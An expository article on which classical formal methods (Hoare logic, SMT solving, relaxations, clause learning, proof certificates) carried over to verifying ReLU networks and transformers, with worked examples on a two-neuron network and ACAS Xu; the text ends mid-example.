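# Which classical formal methods transferred to verifying neural networks and which did not

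## What is proved about a program, and what about a network?

Formal methods use logic and mathematics to prove that hardware or software meets its specification, which is a statement of what the system must do, precise enough to check the system against. A proof covers every possible input, unlike a test, which runs the program on only some. Computer scientists developed the first principled methods in the late 1960s, and the aviation industry now uses methods descended from them on flight software. The international standard for such software has accepted formal methods in certification since a revision in the 2010s (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*).

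A neural network is also a program in the sense that a computer executes it, but its weights, the constants in a long chain of simple arithmetic, come from training on example data rather than from a programmer. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to apply classical formal methods to trained networks. The resulting tools, called verifiers, try to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a stated set. A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen of them. How well each classical method transferred depends a good deal on what there is to prove, which differs between programs and networks.

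### A proof about a program

In a 1949 talk, Alan Turing proposed that programmers make certain a program is correct by writing down assertions for somebody else to check one at a time. Robert Floyd made this a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and two years later Tony Hoare gave it the form it still has, for programs written as text. In *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, Apt and Olderog (2019) go through Hoare's first example, a program that uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, where all variables are nonnegative integers.

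```
{ true }
r := x;  q := 0;
{ x = r + y·q }
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
od
{ x = r + y·q  and  r < y }
```

The conditions in braces are for the proof, and the computer ignores them. The precondition, at the top, states what must be true before the program starts. Here it is "true", so x and y can have any values. The postcondition, at the bottom, states that q is the quotient and r the remainder. The loop invariant, x = r + y·q, is between them and must hold each time the computer reaches the loop.

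Before the first pass, r is x and q is 0, so the invariant x = r + y·q becomes x = x + y·0, which is true. If the invariant holds at the start of a pass, it also holds at the end, because the pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, and (r − y) + y·(q + 1) equals r + y·q. The loop stops when y ≤ r is false, so r < y. This and the invariant together are the postcondition.

For x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and 17 = r + 5q each time. The argument did not depend on these values of x and y or on the number of passes. A condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves always holds, and is called an inductive invariant. Someone has to find it, and according to Apt and Olderog, the success of the proof depends on finding it.

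Hoare's rules guarantee the postcondition only if the program finishes, which is called partial correctness. The proof in the example is therefore correct even though, when y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and never ends. Total correctness also requires that the program stop. To prove this, we assume y > 0 and find a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot fall below zero, in this case r.

A verification tool is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. No fully automatic tool can be both for all programs, because Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that decides correctness in general. Urban and Miné list three ways around this limit: accept help from a human, handle only some programs, or give up completeness. A tool that gives up completeness may fail to finish, or may raise false alarms about correct programs.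 Urban and Miné require every formal method to be sound, though they concede that in practice soundness often comes with conditions. A common one is that the tool reasons about exact real numbers, while the machine calculates with rounded floating-point numbers.

### The classical toolkit

Hand proofs become unmanageable for programs of realistic size, and tools developed over the last few decades automate the work in quite different ways.

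SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving decides whether a formula that combines true-or-false logic with theories such as arithmetic has a solution. To prove a claim, one gives the solver the claim's negation, and the claim is proved if the negation has no solution. Abstract interpretation executes a program on whole sets of values at once. These sets include every value that can occur in a real run, and possibly others, so any property that holds for all of them holds for every real run. Astrée, which uses this method, can analyse C programs of a few million lines. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a crude model of the program and uses each failed proof to add detail. Microsoft has checked Windows device drivers this way.

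Model checking explores every state of a finite model, which suits hardware. Reachability analysis computes a set that encloses every state a system can reach from a given starting set, then checks whether that set contains any unsafe states. Engineers use it for systems that move continuously, such as a car under automatic control. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into components and gives each a contract, which states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. The property of the whole system must follow from these contracts. Proofs in Hoare's style still rely on loop invariants, and supplying them remains one of the main tasks left to the user.

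### A network and the question put to it

Most of the research concerns feedforward ReLU networks. ReLU is the function max(0, x): it passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Such a network alternates between two operations. An affine map multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, and ReLU then acts on each number in the result separately. With k affine maps, the whole network N is

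h₀ = x

hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ·hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), for i = 1, …, k − 1

N(x) = Wₖ·hₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Each entry of a hidden layer hᵢ is a neuron. A neuron is in the active phase when it passes its input on and in the inactive phase when it outputs zero.

In the division program, the postcondition pins down the result completely. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls proof of that kind unrealistic for networks. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, and people train a network for the task precisely because they cannot. What one can still state are partial properties, desirable or undesirable things about the output (where these come from is a difficulty of its own). Albarghouthi writes them in Hoare's manner, with a precondition on the input, a call to the network and a postcondition on the result. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network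 Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the same thing as a formula:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))

A question of this form, called a query, consists of a network N, a condition P on the inputs, and a condition Q on the outputs. P and Q are mostly linear inequalities, and very often P only gives a lower and an upper bound on each input.

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input x that satisfies P and for which N(x) violates Q. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means that the property holds and "satisfiable" means that it fails, which confuses newcomers. Competitors receive their queries in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query also describes the counterexample, so whoever writes it must negate the property by hand. The first version of the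 language had no formally defined meaning, so two tools could interpret the same file differently, and a tool that misread a query could give a sound proof of the wrong property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) supplies a formal syntax, a type system and a semantics.

A complete verifier settles every query, given enough time. A verifier can do this without human help for ReLU networks with linear conditions, although the problem is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that their procedure is sound and complete. However, their implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they state that its soundness is not guaranteed.

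SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is sound but incomplete. It first looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the outputs, and returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to decide. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the range of the outputs from sampled inputs and may report a property as proved because no violation lies within that range. Its developer describes such a verdict as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers clearly consider unsoundness worse than incompleteness, since a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

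### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to try most of the methods on:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The first neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, so the network outputs the absolute value of x. Katz and colleagues use the same network as their running example, though they say its output always equals its input, which is true only when x is not negative.

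The property to prove is "output at most 1.5". In the query, P(x) is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q(y) is y ≤ 1.5. The verifier has to find an x in that interval with N(x) > 1.5 or show that none exists. None exists, because the largest value the network reaches is 1. If the property were "output at most 0.9", x = 0.95 would be a counterexample.

A person who recognises the absolute value sees all this immediately. A verifier starts from the weights, and whether it succeeds depends on how much its method retains of the fact that the two neurons never both give a positive output for the same input.

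### ACAS Xu

The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues advice on turning. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. This raised concern about the memory available in certified flight hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified consists of 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

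Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The precondition in numbers is this:

| Input | Symbol | Condition in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder, in feet | ρ | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 |
| Direction of the intruder, in radians from straight ahead | θ | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 |
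| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians | ψ | ψ ≥ 3.10 |
| Own speed, in feet per second | vₒ | vₒ ≥ 980 |
| Intruder's speed, in feet per second | vᵢ | vᵢ ≥ 960 |

A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means the two aircraft point in opposite directions. The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. If y₁ is that score and y₂ to y₅ are the others, a counterexample is an encounter within these limits for which y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅.

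Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, in a little under eight hours of computing. The competition still uses the benchmark, as 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled every query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, while SuperSimple, which uses a deliberately basic method, settled 92.

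Property 3 is still a narrow claim. It does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. It also concerns a single piece of advice, whereas a flight is a closed-loop system, in which the controller and the world respond to each other step after step. Proving the property therefore does not show whether an aircraft that keeps following the advice avoids the collision.

### Local robustness

It takes someone who knows about aircraft to write property 3. For an image classifier there is usually no counterpart, because no inequality on pixels picks out the pictures that contain a pedestrian. The property that researchers check instead is local robustness: every input within a small distance of a given input gets the same answer. For a given input x₀ and a distance ε,

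for all x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(N(x)) = class(N(x₀))

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so in an image no pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. The class is the position of the winning score, which in most classifiers is the highest. This property fits the standard query, with P as a box around x₀. Running the network once on x₀ gives its class c, and Q requires that score c stay above all the others. A counterexample is an input in the box for which some other score equals or exceeds score c.

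The formula for local robustness does not include the true label of x₀. A network that classifies an image of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and still does so under every small change to the image, is therefore locally robust at that image. A proof at one input is also little evidence of robustness at another. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. They proved robustness at one of them for ε = 0.1, but at another they found a counterexample for ε = 0.05 and could prove robustness only for ε ≤ 0.025.

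For networks that output a quantity rather than a class, Cordeiro and colleagues give a version that requires the output to change by at most some δ when the input changes by at most ε. The small network satisfies this at every point with δ = ε, because the absolute value of x never changes by more than x does.

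## How do networks differ from programs as objects of proof?

A feedforward network lacks most of the features that make ordinary programs hard to verify. It has no loops that run an unknown number of times, no recursion, no separate pointers to the same memory, and no threads whose steps can interleave in any order. Albarghouthi defines it as a directed acyclic graph in which each node applies a fixed function to the outputs of earlier nodes. The graph records only which values each operation needs, so the neurons of one layer can run in any order with the same result.

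The network has no loop, so nobody has to find a loop invariant. It always finishes, after the same number of operations for every input, so the distinction between partial and total correctness no longer matters. Unlike the division program, which works on integers, the network also has a gradient almost everywhere, and a tool can follow it towards a counterexample.

### Why exact verification is possible, and what it costs

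Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that verifies all programs. Such an algorithm does exist for ReLU networks with linear conditions, provided it uses exact real arithmetic rather than floating point. Fixing every neuron's phase, active or inactive, turns the network into a single affine map and the query into a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that known algorithms solve quickly. There are finitely many ways to fix the phases, so trying them all settles the query.

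The small network has two neurons and therefore four combinations of phases:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible inputs | Output | Can it exceed 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | no |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x | no |
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | no |

This proves that the output is at most 1.5. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but known bounds often rule some out. If the query allowed only inputs between 0.2 and 1, the first neuron would have to be active and the second inactive, leaving one case. A neuron is unstable if the known bounds on its input don't determine whether it is active or inactive, and only unstable neurons multiply the number of cases. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

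Most of these phase combinations can never occur. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each neuron changes phase at most once as the input grows, so n neurons divide the input line into at most n + 1 intervals. The count rises steeply with the number of inputs, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time depends on that number.

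### A Boolean formula as a network

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves all their instances efficiently. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the 2017 proof.

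To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence, but a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits those numbers need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases, which take one bit per neuron and can be checked by solving one linear program. A standard theorem about linear programs also limits the number of digits a counterexample needs. By the same argument, verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however many affine operations surround them.

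The other half of the proof turns Boolean formulas into networks. Given a formula made of true-or-false variables, it is NP-complete to decide whether some assignment makes the formula true. If a quick translation turns every formula into a query with the same answer, a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for formulas. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or B)

and a network with inputs a and b between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which stand for nothing, and the construction has to exclude them. The small network N can do this. N(a − ½) is the distance of a from ½, which reaches ½ only when a is 0 or 1.

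Each clause (the part in one pair of brackets) contributes a penalty, which is ReLU(1 − the sum of its terms), with "not A" written as 1 − a. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 if some term is true and 1 if none is. The penalty for the second clause, ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − b), simplifies to ReLU(a − b). Altogether,

y = N(a − ½) + N(b − ½) − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − b)

| a | b | Sum of the two N terms | Penalty for "A or B" | Penalty for "not A or B" | y |
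|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The N terms add up to 1 only if both inputs are 0 or 1, and penalties can only lower the output, so y reaches 1 exactly where the formula is true. A verifier checking the property "output below 1" will find a counterexample such as a = 0, b = 1, which is a satisfying assignment. If we add a third clause, "not B", no assignment satisfies the formula. Then y is 0 at all four corners and the property holds, and proving it amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

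Sälzer and Lange's construction uses a network with a single hidden layer and one output, and it needs 2n + m ReLUs for n variables and m clauses. The original construction was flawed because the part meant to exclude values between 0 and 1 accepted all of them. With every variable set to ½, the terms of any three-term clause add up to 1.5, so even a formula with no solution would have seemed to have one.

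The verifier competition uses the same idea to test its entrants, because the correct answer is known in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) has 50 random formulas with a solution and 50 without. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each becomes a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the formula and one that rejects inputs other than 0 and 1.

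Simplifying the network does not remove the hardness of verification. Sälzer and Lange prove that it remains when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and one output to any output threshold and any set of inputs that contains an open region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* reports that verification remains hard when the weights are small and sparse. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports the same when the weights include a little randomness.

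A verdict that a property fails is easier to justify than a verdict that it holds, because a counterexample is short and quick to check. A proof that no counterexample exists has to rule out every combination of phases, and no known method keeps such proofs short in general.

### What a prover gains from the way people write programs

NP-completeness alone does not make networks harder to verify than programs. Solving Boolean formulas is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large formulas that come from hardware designs. NP-completeness describes the worst case, but the difficulty of a particular query depends on its structure, and the structure of programs makes their queries easier to solve.

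In the division program, r and q have meanings, each assignment changes one variable, and a single equation relates the variables. A larger program is divided into functions, each with a purpose, and most runs skip most of the branches. A prover can use this structure to ignore what is irrelevant to the property. In an ACAS Xu network, each hidden layer has 50 neurons, and each neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input, so there are 2,500 weights between neighbouring hidden layers. No neuron has a name or a stated purpose, and no layer has a stated interface.

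A ReLU is in effect an if statement with one branch for each phase. In a program, an if statement usually separates cases the programmer considered different. Each of the network's 300 ReLUs instead tests a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, and every input passes through all 300.

This also makes statement coverage, a standard measure of testing, useless for networks. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that a set of tests executes, and low coverage means that some code has never run. Pei, Wang and colleagues point out in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that any single input to a network executes every statement. They propose neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. On the small network, x = 0.5 activates one neuron and x = −0.5 the other, so these two tests reach full neuron coverage. But they miss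 that the property "output at most 0.9" fails at x = 0.95.

No one writes a network's weights by hand. A programmer who writes a division loop has a reason to expect it to work, and the invariant x = r + y·q states that reason. Pei and colleagues contrast hand-written logic with deep learning, where training extracts the decision logic from a data set and stores it in millions of opaque weights. Training lowers the error on examples. It does not target property 3 of ACAS Xu, or the exact distance of 1,500 feet at which that property begins to apply, so there is no argument for a proof to follow and less reason to expect the property to hold. When the property fails, usually no single weight can be identified as the mistake.

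### Is a network just a program in a restricted language?

Some researchers think this contrast goes too far. Albarghouthi considers neural networks to be programs, though "ugly" ones. He expects proofs about them to resemble Turing's 1949 proof, which established a small lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. A verifier can do something similar by computing bounds for each neuron and combining them, but it has to compute those bounds without information about what each neuron is for.

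Cordeiro and colleagues object to dividing programs into those that people write and those that emerge from data. They treat robustness as a refinement type, a data type with a condition attached, such as "a number between 0 and 1". They argue that data alone cannot teach a network robustness, because robustness concerns inputs that are not in the data set, so somebody has to specify it, just as for a program.

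Neural networks differ from ordinary programs in ways that matter for verification. Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers struggle with the scale and complexity of neural network code, and that automated testing currently works better, though it cannot prove correctness. So although preconditions, postconditions and the definition of soundness carry over unchanged, tools that rely on the way people write programs do not.

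### Smooth functions, recurrence and attention

Whether verification is decidable depends on the architecture. The argument from phases needs functions made of straight pieces, but many networks use smooth curves such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with sigmoids is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable, and whether that theory is decidable was an open problem at the time. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and for deeper ones if one may relax every constraint by a small tolerance.

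Recurrent networks contain a loop that runs once for each element of the input sequence. When the sequence length is fixed, a verifier can unroll the loop into a feedforward network, but unrolling is not enough to prove a property for sequences of every length.

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, also process sequences. For each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position available to it. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the layer uses to combine the positions. Current verifiers can handle small transformers with fixed-size inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of two image classifiers, each with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The benchmark's proposers deliberately made both classifiers shallow and narrow. The classifiers label about 60% of unaltered images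 correctly.

When texts can be any length, even the basic question of whether a transformer accepts any text at all can be undecidable. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax transformers with just two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a transformer can count how often each token (a word or piece of a word) occurs and test whether the counts solve a given polynomial equation. A verifier that could always tell whether some text passes this test could therefore tell whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Doing this for every polynomial equation is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm solves it.

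The result does not apply to arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, which is what real hardware uses. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that the question is then decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, and therefore outside NP. Limiting the length of the text also makes it decidable, since only finitely many texts remain. For the expressive transformers the paper studies, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary, with 1,000 tokens as 1,000 strokes. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in binary, where 1,000 takes only ten digits, because a short query can then cover very long texts.

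*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified form of attention in which each position looks at exactly one other. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions this takes doubly exponential time, and the result also holds at fixed precision. The proof builds small transformers that act as counters. Each position looks back to the previous number in the text and checks that the current one is larger by exactly one, so the transformer accepts only texts that count to the end. With a more elaborate layout, a transformer whose size is polynomial in n accepts no text shorter than 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10³⁸ for n = 7. Even the shortest counterexample can therefore be too long to write down, unlike for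 a ReLU network, where a violated property always has a counterexample of manageable size.

These results are also about the worst case, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters. But they still describe transformers as "largely out of reach" of verification, in contrast to feedforward networks. Verification is harder still when transformers generate intermediate steps. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that such transformers can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies again.

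C-RASP is a small programming language whose main operation counts the earlier positions at which a condition holds, and theorists use it to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets has one rule that counts opening brackets, another that counts closing brackets, and a third that marks a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and checks them with an ordinary model checker. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. However, no tool can answer every question about C-RASP programs, because even whether a program accepts any input is undecidable in general.

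The classical tools work again on C-RASP programs because these have named rules and sparse dependence. But Jiang, Hague and colleagues learn the programs from examples by a separate search, since existing translations into C-RASP start only from idealised transformers, not trained ones. Their proofs hold for the C-RASP program, which may behave differently from the transformer it stands in for.

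## Did solvers for logic with arithmetic (SMT) transfer?

An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a program that does arithmetic. Most follow a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is a method from the early 1960s for solving Boolean formulas. T stands for a theory, in this case linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

The Boolean search gives one variable a value, works out which other values follow, and repeats. Each choice adds arithmetic conditions. The theory solver checks whether any numbers satisfy all the conditions so far, and if none do, the search goes back and tries the opposite value. If every choice fails, the formula has no solution.

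A ReLU fits this scheme as an if-then-else constraint. If b is the neuron's input and f its output,

if b ≥ 0 then f = b, else f = 0

For the small network and the property "output at most 1.5", the solver has to find numbers that satisfy

−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, f₁ = ReLU(x), f₂ = ReLU(−x), y = f₁ + f₂, y > 1.5

Suppose the search starts by making the first neuron active, so that x ≥ 0 and f₁ = x. The second neuron's input, −x, is then at most 0, so f₂ = 0 and y = x ≤ 1. This contradicts y > 1.5, so the theory solver rejects the choice. The first neuron must therefore be inactive, which means x < 0 and f₁ = 0. Then y = f₂ = −x ≤ 1, which again contradicts y > 1.5. No choices remain, so the property holds. Two neurons have four combinations of phases, but the search needs only two cases because the arithmetic determines the second neuron's phase once the first is fixed.

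### General solvers on real networks

Any SMT solver for linear arithmetic accepts this encoding, but on larger networks the arithmetic determines the phases of fewer neurons, and the Boolean search must try combinations of phases one at a time. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and the optimisation package Gurobi on two ACAS Xu networks, using eight simple queries that all had solutions and a limit of four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases and otherwise ran out of time. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating point.

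General solvers still have this difficulty. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that cvc5, the successor to CVC4, did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues moved the ReLU into the arithmetic solver. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated bounds one at a time. A repair often violates another bound, so simplex continues until no bound is violated or one cannot be repaired. Reluplex treats the input b and output f of each ReLU as separate variables. It lets f differ temporarily from max(0, b) and repairs the mismatch in the same way as a violated bound.

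In their example, x in the small network must be between 0 and 1 and the output must be between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
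| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

(The real algorithm stores a broken equation as an auxiliary variable that should be zero but isn't.) Reluplex finds the solution x = 0.5 without fixing the phase of either neuron. But repairs could go on forever, so after repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits the query into two cases, one for each phase of that neuron.

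Reluplex also tightens bounds during the search, which can settle a neuron's phase without a split. In the small network, with x between −1 and 1, bounding each neuron separately gives only y ≤ 2, so proving y ≤ 1.5 takes one split. Tightening then settles the other neuron. On ACAS Xu, too, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the rest.

These results were a large advance in 2017, since earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. One ACAS Xu property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of 45 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. For another property, it found an input for which a network and the lookup table it was meant to replace gave different results.

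### Planet and Marabou

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, took a different route. His tool, Planet, leaves the choice of phases to an ordinary Boolean solver, Minisat, and checks each partial choice with a linear program. Neurons without a fixed phase enter that program through a relaxation. If a neuron's input b lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the relaxation requires f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and

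f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without any split.

Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi on 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Both general solvers were too slow to be practical until he gave them the relaxation as extra constraints. Yices was still slower than Planet after this change, but Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Much of the gain therefore came from the relaxation, which an optimiser can use without a Boolean solver.

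Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds relaxations and can also split the input ranges, which works well when there are only five inputs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

### Learning from failed cases

Modern Boolean solvers get much of their speed from conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination everywhere in the search. Suppose a solver has fixed the phases of twenty neurons, and the contradiction depends on only two of them. The new clause rules out a quarter of all phase combinations, including many that the search has not reached. But if the clause lists all twenty choices, it rules out only the branch the solver has just finished.

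In early network verifiers, the clause often contained the whole list. Knowing that a linear program has no solution does not show which phases are responsible. Ehlers observed that the reason often involves relatively few neurons, and he used elastic filtering to find them. This procedure allows each phase constraint to be violated by some amount and minimises a weighted sum of the violations. It then enforces the constraint with the largest violation and solves the linear program again, repeating these steps until the enforced constraints alone have no solution. The resulting clauses were much shorter, but finding each one required solving several more linear programs. On a difficult query about handwritten digits, Planet still learned long clauses and ran out of time after four hours.

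SMT solvers have ways to find a small contradictory set of constraints with less computation. Ehlers suspected that these work poorly on networks, because so many of a network's constraints have nothing to do with the choice of phases. Reluplex used a weaker form of conflict analysis. If it found a contradiction after eight nested splits that already followed from the first five, it could undo the last three at once.

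Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Reluplex and Planet lost most of the benefit of clause learning by moving case splits into the arithmetic solver. This criticism fits Reluplex better than Planet, which does pass clauses to Minisat. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, gives every neuron a Boolean variable for its phase. Its theory solver uses linear programming and fast bound propagation, and passes a neuron's phase to the Boolean search whenever the bounds determine it. If the search seems stuck, NeuralSAT restarts with a different order of neurons but keeps the learned clauses, which remain true for the same query.

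On 60 deliberately hard image-classification problems, NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Duong and colleagues present the difference as evidence for clause learning, since a restart without learned clauses would only repeat the search in another order. However, both versions learned clauses, so the experiment did not measure their effect directly. On the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause contained 16 of them. Such a clause can exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of neuron states, or one in 65,536. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which does not learn clauses, solved all 60 problems.

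In *DEEPCDCL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) add clause learning to Marabou. They found elastic filtering too slow to run inside the search, so separate threads analyse failed branches and share any clauses they find while the main search continues. In one example, DeepCDCL explored 17 states to prove a property, compared with 179 for Marabou. Across the tests, DeepCDCL proved at least 47 more properties than Marabou, but it found six fewer counterexamples on the digit networks. Liu and colleagues explain that once the tool enters a part of the search with no counterexample, it stays there until it has proved that none exists.

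PICID, the verifier by Isac and colleagues, connects Marabou to the Boolean solver CaDiCaL. It derives its clauses from a proof that the failed case is impossible, so it does not need to solve extra linear programs to find out which phases were responsible.

### A proof that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs, most of them use floating-point arithmetic, and several have reported false results in the yearly competition. SMT researchers addressed the same problem with proof certificates, records of a solver's reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. This idea transferred well because the arithmetic in each case is linear. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them gives a plainly false statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers are the certificate, and the simplex algorithm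 can produce them as it runs.

Isac and colleagues give an example with three inputs, i₁, i₂ and i₃, each between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons and the output

o = ReLU(2i₂ + i₃) − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

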